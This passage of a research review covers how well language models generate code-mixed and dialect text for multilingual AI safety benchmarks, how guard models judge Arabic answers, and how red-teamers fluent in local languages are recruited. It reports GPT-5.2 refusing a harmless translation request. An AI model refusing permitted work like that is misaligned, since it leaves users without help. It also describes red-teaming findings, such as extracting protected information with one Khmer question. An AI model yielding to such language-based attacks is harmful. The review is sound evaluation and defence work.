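| Bengali, Latin letters | 4.03 | 3.05 | 4.51 |
| Urdu, native script | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.70 |
| Urdu, Latin letters | 4.17 | 2.47 | 4.12 |
| French | 2.48 | 1.09 | 3.22 |

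Across all 16 forms, sentences built on the other language's grammar averaged 4.0 (Winata and colleagues report 3.88), and those built on English grammar averaged 3.0. One question asks for the name of the kibbutz where the singer Simon Le Bon lived. The Hindi rater gave a version beginning *What is the naam of the kibbutz* 1 for naturalness and a version entirely in Hindi 5.

That second sentence contains no English apart from names and the word "kibbutz". Several other published examples that scored 5, in Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, are also ordinary sentences in one language with a foreign name or title. Raters may therefore have rewarded some sentences for not mixing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish rater thought consistent grammar mattered more than the amount of mixing. Still, a safety team that asks a model for Hinglish should check that it hasn't received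 plain Hindi.

Another problem with the Hindi scores is that a sentence can get nearly full marks for naturalness in a form that few people would send. The rater found the mixtures fluent and scored the Devanagari versions slightly higher than the Latin ones, but pointed out that people mostly write such mixtures in Latin letters when they chat. GPT-5.2 often used Devanagari. It also tended to make the questions more polished than the English originals, while real Hinglish messages, like the one to the Indian maternal health service, are much less tidy.

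In Bengali, the rater found short romanised sentences close to how people talk. Longer ones were less natural, and the model often used bookish constructions that nobody says aloud. It also respelled English words by their Bengali pronunciation, such as *apel* for "apple" and *sarjon* for "surgeon". The French mixtures kept their meaning almost perfectly (4.86 for accuracy with French grammar) but switched language on single prepositions and articles, which bilingual people rarely do.

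Most languages, including Hindi and Bengali, had only one rater, and many raters do research in computational linguistics or related fields. Their idea of natural Hinglish may differ from that of a teenager in Delhi. Trivia questions are also more formal than most chat messages, which may explain some of the stiffness.

Better instructions help somewhat. Gupta and colleagues report that giving a model a definition of code-mixing and rules about where to switch works better than telling it to act as a bilingual speaker. For stress tests, they recommend rigid rules, such as replacing every noun with its translation. These rules control how much mixing a test contains, but the text won't resemble what users write.

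The choice of mixture can also change a test's results. Winata and colleagues had eleven models answer the trivia questions, and the models did slightly better on mixtures with English grammar, which the raters liked least. They averaged 14.9 on these, 14.4 on mixtures with the other language's grammar, and 16.9 on the original English questions. The difference between the two kinds of mixture was much larger in some cases, such as Japanese, where OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored 26.0 with English grammar and 13.0 with Japanese grammar. A team that tests a model on unnatural mixtures could therefore overestimate how well it understands real ones.

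Models also sometimes refuse to write the text. GPT-5.2 declined to mix Urdu into a harmless question about whom a British linguist married in 1985, on the grounds that his wife might be a private individual. Safety teams need harmful questions, which models may refuse more often.

### Writing in Latin letters

In a related task, Sharma and colleagues had four models rewrite 142 English question-and-answer pairs in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The pairs came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

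The main automatic measure, BGE-M3, scores how similar in meaning the romanised answer is to the English one, with 1 as a perfect match. A separate software check gave zero to any answer that was empty, copied from the English, stuck in a loop or partly in another script. Native speakers, one per language, gave 72 of the answers a score out of 12 for naturalness, grammar, word choice, register and usability.

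| Model | Native speakers' score (of 12) | Similarity score | Answers given zero (of 426) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.73 | 0.790 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.30 | 0.786 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.91 | 0.686 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 4.48 | 0.641 | 40 |

The similarity score ranks the four models in the same order as the native speakers do, although the paper's title claims that generation fails where automatic metrics succeed. The score is much worse at telling a good answer from a bad one. For 16 of the 142 Telugu answers, Qwen copied the original English word for word. Before the software check, those copies scored a perfect 1.0, while Qwen's real romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. One of Gemini's Telugu answers, with a Russian word in the middle of a sentence, scored 0.81 for similarity and 3 out of 12 from the native speaker. A good Hindi answer from Claude scored 0.84 for similarity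 and 11 out of 12 from a native speaker.

Finding a Russian word or a copied English answer doesn't take a native speaker. A short program can count non-Latin characters, and it would have caught the 24 Telugu answers (16.9%) in which Gemini used another script. This check matters when comparing models, because leaving out those failed answers would raise Gemini's Telugu similarity score from 0.630 to about 0.76 (Sharma and colleagues give 0.82), not far below GPT-5.5's 0.794.

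Software is much less help with register. The native speakers often described Gemini's answers as too formal, and its Hindi used Sanskrit-derived words that people wouldn't use in a casual message. Answers from Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini also tended to follow English sentence structure, with Indian words substituted for the English ones. These answers resemble the bookish Bengali that GPT-5.2 wrote. A team that runs safety tests with formal Hindi in Latin letters may think it has covered everyday language when it has only changed the script.

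How much the metrics understate the difference between the models is less certain. Native speakers scored GPT-5.5 1.43 points higher than Claude, while the similarity scores differ by only 0.004, which Sharma and colleagues call a 357-fold underestimate. But the first figure is on a 12-point scale and the second is on a scale from 0 to 1. On a common scale, the ratio would be about 30. The figures also come from different sets of answers. The researchers chose the 72 answers for native speakers to score partly to include failures, and Claude had more failures than GPT-5.5, so the gap between the models on typical answers could be smaller. The paper also describes Claude's writing as the most natural, although the native speakers' scores favour GPT-5.5.

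The study also had Claude Opus 4.8 score the same answers, and its scores differed from the native speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. Claude gave one of Gemini's answers 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3. So a model can write romanised text fairly well and still judge it poorly.

### Translating requests into Arabic dialects

Translation is an easier task than writing because someone else has already decided what the request should say. It is also where a model could save the most work. Abdelnasser and colleagues needed each of SalamahBench's 8,270 harmful requests in five dialects, or 41,350 translations. They used this procedure:

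1. Gemini 3.5 Flash drafts a translation from Modern Standard Arabic into the dialect.
2. The same model compares its draft with the original and revises it. It checks that the wording is natural, the grammar is right, nothing is missing, and the tone and safety-related terms are the same.
3. A second model, Gemma 4 (31B), checks whether the result is a translation or a refusal to translate.
4. If it is a refusal, Gemini starts again, up to two more times.
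5. If Gemini still refuses, Gemma translates the request itself.

The third step matters because a translator is most likely to refuse the worst requests, and dropping those would make a benchmark milder without anyone noticing. An earlier Arabic test set, PGPrompts, lost some prompts this way. In SalamahBench, Gemma detected 157 refusals among the first translations, and the retries and the fallback model resolved all but two.

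When the researchers tested Gemma on this check, it correctly sorted 99.9% of 5,580 items, about half of which were refusals that they had put in place of real translations. But outright refusals are easy to recognise. A translator can also comply but make a request milder without saying so, which a refusal check would miss. The GovTech team suspected GPT-4o mini of softening Singlish comments in this way when it translated them into Tamil.

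The researchers chose the procedure by comparing it with two simpler ones on 100 passages in each of the five dialects. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the results out of 100. Translations that the translation model had revised averaged 99.2, compared with 95.5 for direct translations, and naturalness rose from 92.6 to 98.6. These scores are weak evidence of quality because the judge belongs to the same model family as the translator and scored nearly the same qualities that the translator was told to improve.

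The audit by native speakers is better evidence. It covered 120 of the Egyptian translations, ten from each of the benchmark's 12 harm categories. The raters saw each translation next to the original in standard Arabic and scored it from 1 to 5.

| What the native speakers judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 4.99 |
| Keeps the harmful intent | 4.98 |
| Grammar | 4.97 |
| Sounds natural | 4.73 |
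| Is really Egyptian, not standard Arabic with a few dialect words | 4.59 |

The average score of 4.98 for harmful intent is reassuring. The 120 translations lost only two or three points between them, so Gemini hardly ever softened a request. If each translation received one score, they lost 49 points on the last measure. At least 93.3% of them scored 4 or 5 on every measure, so between 25 and 49 lost at least a point for not being fully Egyptian. Most of these faults are probably small, such as one word that is too formal, but they are the same kind that speakers found in the Hindi and Bengali text.

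The paper does not report the number of raters or how well they agreed. Raters who can see the original may also be more forgiving, because they know what an odd phrase is supposed to mean. A harder test would mix the translations with requests written by Egyptians, without telling raters which were which.

Abdelnasser and colleagues could have run a similar test. Two of their sources contain Arabic that native speakers wrote, some of it in dialect, but few of those prompts are labelled by dialect. The researchers therefore converted everything to Modern Standard Arabic, and the model translated that into the five dialects. This gave them the same request in every variety, which the benchmark needs, but it also replaced some people's own dialect with a model's version. Comparing the two versions would show what conversion and translation lose.

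Nobody has yet audited the Saudi, Moroccan, Syrian and Lebanese translations, though the researchers say audits are under way. The Egyptian result may not apply to the other dialects, because training data probably contains more Egyptian than, for example, Moroccan. SalamahBench's largest rises in unsafe answers were in Lebanese and Moroccan, so those are the translations to audit first. If the Moroccan requests are unnatural, odd wording could explain part of the apparent effect of dialect.

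### Judging answers in standard Arabic

To choose a judge for SalamahBench, Abdelnasser and colleagues collected 1,440 answers from the three Arabic-centred models. Two experts labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They found 610 unsafe and 830 safe. The table shows how three guard models did on the same answers. The false-alarm counts and kappas are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

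| Guard model | Unsafe answers found (of 610) | Safe answers wrongly flagged (of 830) | Kappa with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 543 (89.0%) | 153 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 143 (23.4%) | 32 | 0.22 |
| PolyGuard | 41 (6.7%) | 21 | 0.05 |
| Majority vote of the three | 174 (28.5%) | 28 | 0.28 |

PolyGuard labelled 59.0% of the answers correctly, only slightly more than the 57.6% that a program calling every answer safe would have scored. The majority vote did much worse than Qwen3Guard alone because the other two guard models missed most of the unsafe answers and outvoted it. Using several model judges is therefore no protection unless someone has checked each of them.

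The first two experts agreed on 85.8% of the answers (kappa 0.71) before the third stepped in. Qwen3Guard, the best guard model on this set, matched the final labels about as well as these two experts matched each other. But it was too strict on some subjects. In the group on child sexual exploitation, it wrongly flagged about 31 of the 87 safe answers, and labelling every answer in that group safe would have been slightly more accurate.

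The 89.0% recall may also be too high for the full benchmark. The researchers aimed for a sample in which at least one guard model had flagged about half the answers, but Qwen3Guard flagged only 11% of all the answers from these models. The sample therefore underrepresents unsafe answers that every guard model missed. If all 67 of Qwen3Guard's misses came from the unflagged half of the sample, about one in eleven unflagged answers would be unsafe, and Qwen3Guard's recall over the full benchmark would be only slightly above 50%. This is a pessimistic case, because the other guard models probably flagged some of the 67, but it shows that recall depends heavily on how the researchers chose the answers.

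None of this tests whether a guard model can read dialect. The requests were in six varieties, but the guard models labelled the answers, 98.47% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic. A guard model that understood no dialect could have scored within a percentage point or two of the same results. The lack of a proper test will matter more as Arabic models learn to reply in the user's dialect.

FanarGuard, a filter made for Arabic, comes a little closer to such a test because it reads the request along with the answer. The researchers tried it on 120 of the answers. It labelled 101 correctly but flagged only 7 of the 24 unsafe ones. The sample is too small to show whether dialect requests caused the misses.

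The three Arabic-centred chatbots are too inaccurate to judge answers in a safety test. When Abdelnasser and colleagues asked them to label the same answers as refusals, safe, controversial or unsafe, Karnak chose the right label 59.3% of the time, ALLaM 51.3% and Fanar 47.0%. These figures shouldn't be compared directly with Qwen3Guard's 84.7%, because sorting answers into four groups is harder than sorting them into two. Fanar correctly labelled 65.6% of Karnak's answers, but only 37.1% of ALLaM's and 38.3% of its own.

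GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with a person on *ArabicDialectSafety* (kappa = 0.44), which is another reason to be careful, though that test doesn't isolate dialect either.

### Labelling Singlish with models

The best case for letting language models judge an everyday variety comes from Singapore. Models largely built RabakBench, one of the Singlish test sets on which LionGuard 2 did well. Its developers started with real Singlish comments and used models to turn some of them into harder test cases. Several models then labelled each text for different kinds of harm, and a majority vote decided each label. Models also translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

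As with LionGuard 2, people labelled a sample by hand, and the developers chose the labelling models that agreed best with those labels. A vote among models is much more trustworthy when each has first matched human labels. In the Arabic results, a majority vote of three unchecked guard models would have missed more than 70% of the unsafe answers.

Even with a larger sample, the chosen models could all misread the same slang. Their vote would then record the mistake as the correct answer, and a filter that made the same mistake would be marked correct. Models can also process some Singlish already, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work for Moroccan Arabic, where a team might not find three models that match its labellers.

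### Which work still needs people

The table's judgement on each task is based on the models these studies tested. Newer models may do better, but somebody would have to test them.

| Task | Can a model do it? | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting refusals, copied English and the wrong script | Yes, and ordinary software can do some of it | Very little |
| Translating harmful requests into Egyptian Arabic | Mostly | Check a sample and correct wording that is too formal |
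| Translating them into Moroccan, Lebanese, Syrian or Saudi Arabic | Unknown | Audit a sample before anyone relies on the results |
| Writing Hinglish or romanised Hindi | The meaning is usually right, but the style often isn't | Choose the script and rewrite or reject stiff sentences |
| Judging answers in standard Arabic | The best guard model can, but others fail badly | Test the guard model on labelled answers first |
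| Judging text in Singlish | Probably, with carefully chosen models | Label the sample used to choose them |
| Judging answers in an Arabic dialect | Almost no evidence | Do the judging |
| Judging whether text sounds natural | Poorly, in the one direct comparison | Do the judging |

When a language model does the translating, people's work mostly shifts from writing to checking. Repeating the Egyptian audit in SalamahBench's other four dialects would mean reading 480 translations, about 1% of the 41,350 that Gemini produced. One speaker of each dialect could probably do it in a few days, whereas writing 8,270 requests by hand in each dialect would take a team months.

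A small audit finds common faults but misses rare ones. If Gemini changed the meaning of one request in 200, a sample of 120 would more likely than not include none of these errors, even though about 40 of the 8,270 requests in that dialect would be wrong. The errors would hardly affect an average over the whole benchmark, but they could affect a category with only 106 or 110 requests, where a handful of unsafe answers can double the unsafe-answer rate. A team with little time from dialect speakers should have them read every translation in the smallest and most serious categories and a sample of the rest.

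## How rare is this skill among AI safety researchers?

Published AI safety research rarely covers everyday varieties of language, but knowledge of them may be much more common among the researchers. Counts of papers and test sets, and reports of whom organisations recruited as testers, are only indirect evidence of researchers' skills. For example, these counts would miss a safety researcher from Cairo who writes to her family in Egyptian Arabic every day but publishes only on English.

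### How much safety research looks beyond English

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) between 2020 and 2024. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by five at the start of that period and by 83 at the end. Yong and colleagues conclude that even widely used languages other than English get little attention.

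The lead would have grown even if English's share had stayed the same, because the field grew. If three quarters of papers covered only English, the lead would be five in a year with ten papers and 83 in a year with 166. The figures are therefore good evidence that English dominates, but weak evidence that its dominance has grown.

Other reviewers have criticised how Yong and colleagues chose papers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) faults their review and two others for lacking a formal method, such as explicit rules for including papers. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, add that Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety". A paper about detecting insults in Hinglish may use neither word. The search probably misses some of the people with the most relevant language skills,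 because they describe their work as hate-speech detection or content moderation.

Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and found 111 languages in the datasets. Chinese appeared most often, in 22 datasets, and Arabic and Hindi were in the top ten. But they counted all variants of a language as one, because some papers don't specify which variant they test. The review therefore shows that Arabic is fairly well represented, but not whether anyone tested Moroccan Arabic. The researchers also left out papers about a single language, which would exclude a study devoted to Arabic dialects.

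### Which safety tests include everyday varieties

The most direct count comes from *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), which scored 27 safety benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 on how well they cover dialect and code-switching.

| Coverage of dialect and code-switching | Number of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
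| Standard variety only | 18 | MultiJail, WildGuard |
| Partial | 6 | IndoSafety, AraSafe, AfriHate |
| Systematic | 3 | RabakBench, SGToxicGuard, CSRT |

The average score was 0.44 out of 2, the lowest for any of the nine features Mustafa and Wu examined. Two of the 18 benchmarks in the first row cover only English. Without those two, 16 of the remaining 25 benchmarks cover only standard forms.

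The three systematic benchmarks are weak evidence that this expertise is common. CSRT is the set of ten-language sentences that GPT-4o assembled, so making it took no knowledge of any mixture that people use. The other two come from Singapore, and Roy Ka-Wei Lee worked on both. If a few people had chosen other projects, the bottom row might contain no test of a variety that people speak.

The boundaries between the scores are uncertain. When Wu independently scored 12 of the works, she and Mustafa agreed only slightly better than chance on this feature (a weighted kappa of 0.21). They then tightened the definitions and applied them to the whole collection. Some scores remain debatable. For example, IndoSafety is scored as partial, although it compares the same requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian.

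The review also omits two benchmarks from 2026, SalamahBench and *ArabicDialectSafety*, that make dialect a central part of the test. Arabic dialects are therefore better covered than the table suggests, though adding these two would not change the overall pattern.

### Code-switching experts who rarely work on safety

There is much more research on code-switching than on code-switching in AI safety. *The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 400 papers published up to October 2022. Hindi mixed with English was the most common pair, with 128 papers, followed by Spanish with English (86) and Chinese with English (47). Very few papers were about a Middle Eastern language mixed with English.

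In ACL venues, 63 papers were about identifying the languages in a text, and 61 were about whether its tone is positive or negative. Only 25 were about detecting abusive or offensive language, the task closest to safety. Sixteen of those 25 came from shared tasks, competitions in which organisers supply labelled text and teams build software to classify it. A team can enter without speaking the language, so the number of papers is a poor guide to how many people can read it competently.

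All of this work predates ChatGPT, but safety has remained a small part of the field. Sheth and colleagues, who reviewed 327 studies from the era of large language models, still list safety as underexplored. They discuss it briefly, mentioning an evaluation in Kazakh and Russian, and attacks that use mixed language to trigger behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

Few red-teaming studies use Hinglish, although researchers had published well over a hundred papers on mixed Hindi and English by 2022. The lack of safety tests is therefore more likely because code-switching researchers and AI safety researchers seldom work together than because language expertise is missing. At least one person, Zheng-Xin Yong, has worked in both fields, helping to write the code-switching survey and later leading the review of multilingual safety.

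That argument is weaker for other mixtures. Winata and colleagues cite only a handful of papers on Arabic mixed with French, which is common in North Africa. A safety team looking for published experts on that mixture would have few names to start from, even though millions of people use it.

### What developers disclose about their own tests

Companies that build models may have more of this expertise than their publications show. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published system reports, which describe a model and how its developer tested it. Five of the reports described multilingual safety work.

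Some of the other 19 models may have had such testing too, because a developer can run a test and leave it out of the report. The count dates from 2025. It covers languages as a whole, so a developer that tested a model in standard French and Mandarin would count as having done multilingual work without needing anyone who could read Hinglish or Moroccan Arabic.

At least one company has had a product tested in everyday forms of language. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes a chatbot that explains staff benefits to employees of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. Testers tried it in Thai, romanised Thai, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When asked a question in Thai, it named particular shares in a way that employees could take as investment advice.

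The article doesn't compare results across the four forms, so it provides no evidence that romanised Thai was riskier. It also doesn't include who wrote the questions or whether they used software to convert them. But the test shows that a company may check how its users actually write, even for a narrow internal tool.

### Whom OpenAI recruited for Hinglish

OpenAI has found people to write in Hinglish, but for a test of knowledge, not safety. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, which is listed separately from Hindi and English. OpenAI says it added Hinglish because people switch languages so often in conversation.

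OpenAI and its partners found 261 experts across India, including journalists, linguists, artists and academics. The experts wrote the questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, and reviewed each other's work. OpenAI required them to have native-level command of English and the relevant language, and deep knowledge of a subject.

These requirements don't guarantee skill in everyday language. The experts OpenAI describes include a Telugu screenwriter, a Kannada dictionary editor and a professor of architecture who specialises in temples. They are well qualified to write difficult questions about Indian culture, but the Hinglish writers may not have used Hinglish every day. OpenAI doesn't report how many people wrote the Hinglish questions or how it checked that their mix of Hindi and English sounded natural.

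IndQA is still good evidence that a large developer can recruit experts in a mixed variety when it chooses to. The same partners could presumably help find people to write and judge safety tests, although some experts who would write about food or film might not want to read threats all day.

### Whom Singapore recruited for red-teaming

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, began with people who knew languages and cultures and taught them to test models. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a November 2024 contest in which 54 people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural stereotypes, in English and in a language of their own country.

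IMDA worked with a partner institute in each country to choose experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. The organisers describe these participants as mainly cultural and linguistic experts, not AI experts, and expected few to know how to evaluate a model. The organisers trained them to use the testing platform, gave them a written guide and suggested ways to ask questions that might bring out a stereotype.

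During half a day of testing, the participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, about 25 per participant. A later online round with 308 participants produced another 1,887. People who know the relevant language and culture can evidently learn this kind of testing quickly.

But this was one of the easier kinds of safety testing. IMDA asked participants to behave like ordinary users, and 86% of the successful attempts took only one prompt. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon takes technical knowledge that people can't learn in an afternoon. Some participants also had a head start. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from institutions including the Japan AI Safety Institute, a national research centre for language models and the Japan Deep Learning Association.

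The participants had more success in their own languages. Annotators accepted 67% of the answers flagged in regional languages and 49% of those flagged in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the participants' command of each language played a part. Staff connected with IMDA graded the English answers, while one appointed annotator per country graded those in its own language, so some of the gap could also come from differences in how strictly they graded.

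The contest did not formally include everyday varieties such as Singlish and Hinglish. Singapore's team tested English and Malay, and India's tested English and Hindi. Even Singapore, which has the best safety tests for Singlish, did not recruit for it here. Some participants may have written informally, since they were told to imitate normal use, but the list of languages doesn't distinguish informal from standard wording.

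IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports early results from a second contest. This time, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make applications reveal protected information. In one comparison, extracting the information took over an hour and 58 techniques in English, but only one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia.

This single comparison suggests that a tester who knows the language may sometimes need very little skill in attacking models, but it can't establish how much weaker the safeguards are in Khmer. The contest also gave separate prizes to the top participants from each country for their work in regional languages, which a single ranking based on English would have hidden.

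### Too few speakers, or too few invitations?

A shortage of speakers can't explain the lack of tests for large dialects such as Egyptian. Zaghouani and colleagues found enough native speakers to write a large test set within weeks. Mustafa and Wu describe similar efforts. For AraSafe, 110 native Arabic speakers from eight countries supplied about 12,000 prompts, and for a Bengali test of moral judgement, 30 speakers wrote 3,000 items by hand.

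Finding speakers of a particular variety is harder. About two thirds of AraSafe's contributors came from Egypt, which leaves roughly 37 people for the other seven countries, an average of about five each. A project can therefore have many Arabic speakers but none who can judge text in Algerian Arabic.

Paying dialect readers need not be a serious obstacle for small jobs. RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages, paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its prompts. Auditing a sample of 480 translations from the four unchecked dialects in SalamahBench would take 32 hours at four minutes each, and cost about $1,700 at the higher rate. Finding and training the right readers and comparing their scores would add to the cost, but a well-funded laboratory could easily afford it. Writing thousands of new prompts in every dialect would cost much more.

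People who speak an everyday variety and also have safety training are presumably much rarer than people who only speak one. The counts of papers and test sets don't measure how many there are, and the number needed depends on the work. In Singapore's first contest, the organisers supplied the method and the participants the language, so few people needed both. The work is harder to divide when a tester has to adapt a disguised request over a long conversation in Moroccan Arabic while judging whether the answers are dangerous.

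Organisations also seem to overlook people who already have the skill. When papers don't state which variety they tested, readers can't tell whose expertise went into them. Many language technology researchers work on Hinglish, but few safety tests cover it. Meta's moderators already judge posts in Arabic dialects, so they would be natural candidates for testing its chatbots, though experience with users' posts doesn't automatically prepare someone to grade a model's answers.

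It is harder to say how many safety researchers at AI companies grew up with a dialect and have never had a reason to mention it. If there are many, a company could fill some of its gaps by asking its own staff; otherwise it will have to find people outside the company.

### Why might the skill be scarce?

One proposed cause is schooling in the standard language or in English, in which researchers from many countries do most of their professional writing. An educated Egyptian who still speaks Egyptian Arabic might therefore treat the standard as the proper language for a test, just as the educated Arabs in Ferguson's account treated it as the proper language to teach foreigners. Applying that account to safety research is a guess.

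Low prestige could have a similar effect. A job applicant who looks down on everyday speech would be unlikely to list Moroccan Arabic or Hinglish as a qualification. Mustafa and Wu attribute Singapore's strong record partly to Singlish's status as a recognised national vernacular, which would fit this explanation. But they also mention government investment in AI safety, and we can't separate the effects of status and money using one country.

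The lack of certificates may slow recruitment. There are few ready-made tests of Arabic dialects, so a recruiter has no simple way to check whether an applicant knows Tunisian. Zaghouani and colleagues gave candidates a qualification task of their own, and OpenAI relied on partners to find its experts. Recruiters can therefore test for the skill without certificates, and the missing certificates matter most when nobody involved in hiring knows the variety.

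All three explanations are plausible, but no one has proven that they affect who works in AI safety. None of them would explain why researchers have studied Hinglish extensively for other purposes but seldom for safety.

There is somewhat better evidence for the role of institutional support. Mustafa and Wu find that the languages with the most safety tests by native speakers, including Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, tend to be those in which institutions have invested. This is only an association, and institutions may also invest where capable researchers already work. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

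Funding for a language doesn't automatically reach its everyday varieties either. Both Bengali safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's collection score zero for dialect and code-switching. So do eight of the collection's ten general-ability benchmarks, including one for which in-house linguists covered 22 Indian languages. Research outside safety therefore neglects everyday varieties too, and a safety team that builds multilingual tests in the usual way will probably leave them out.
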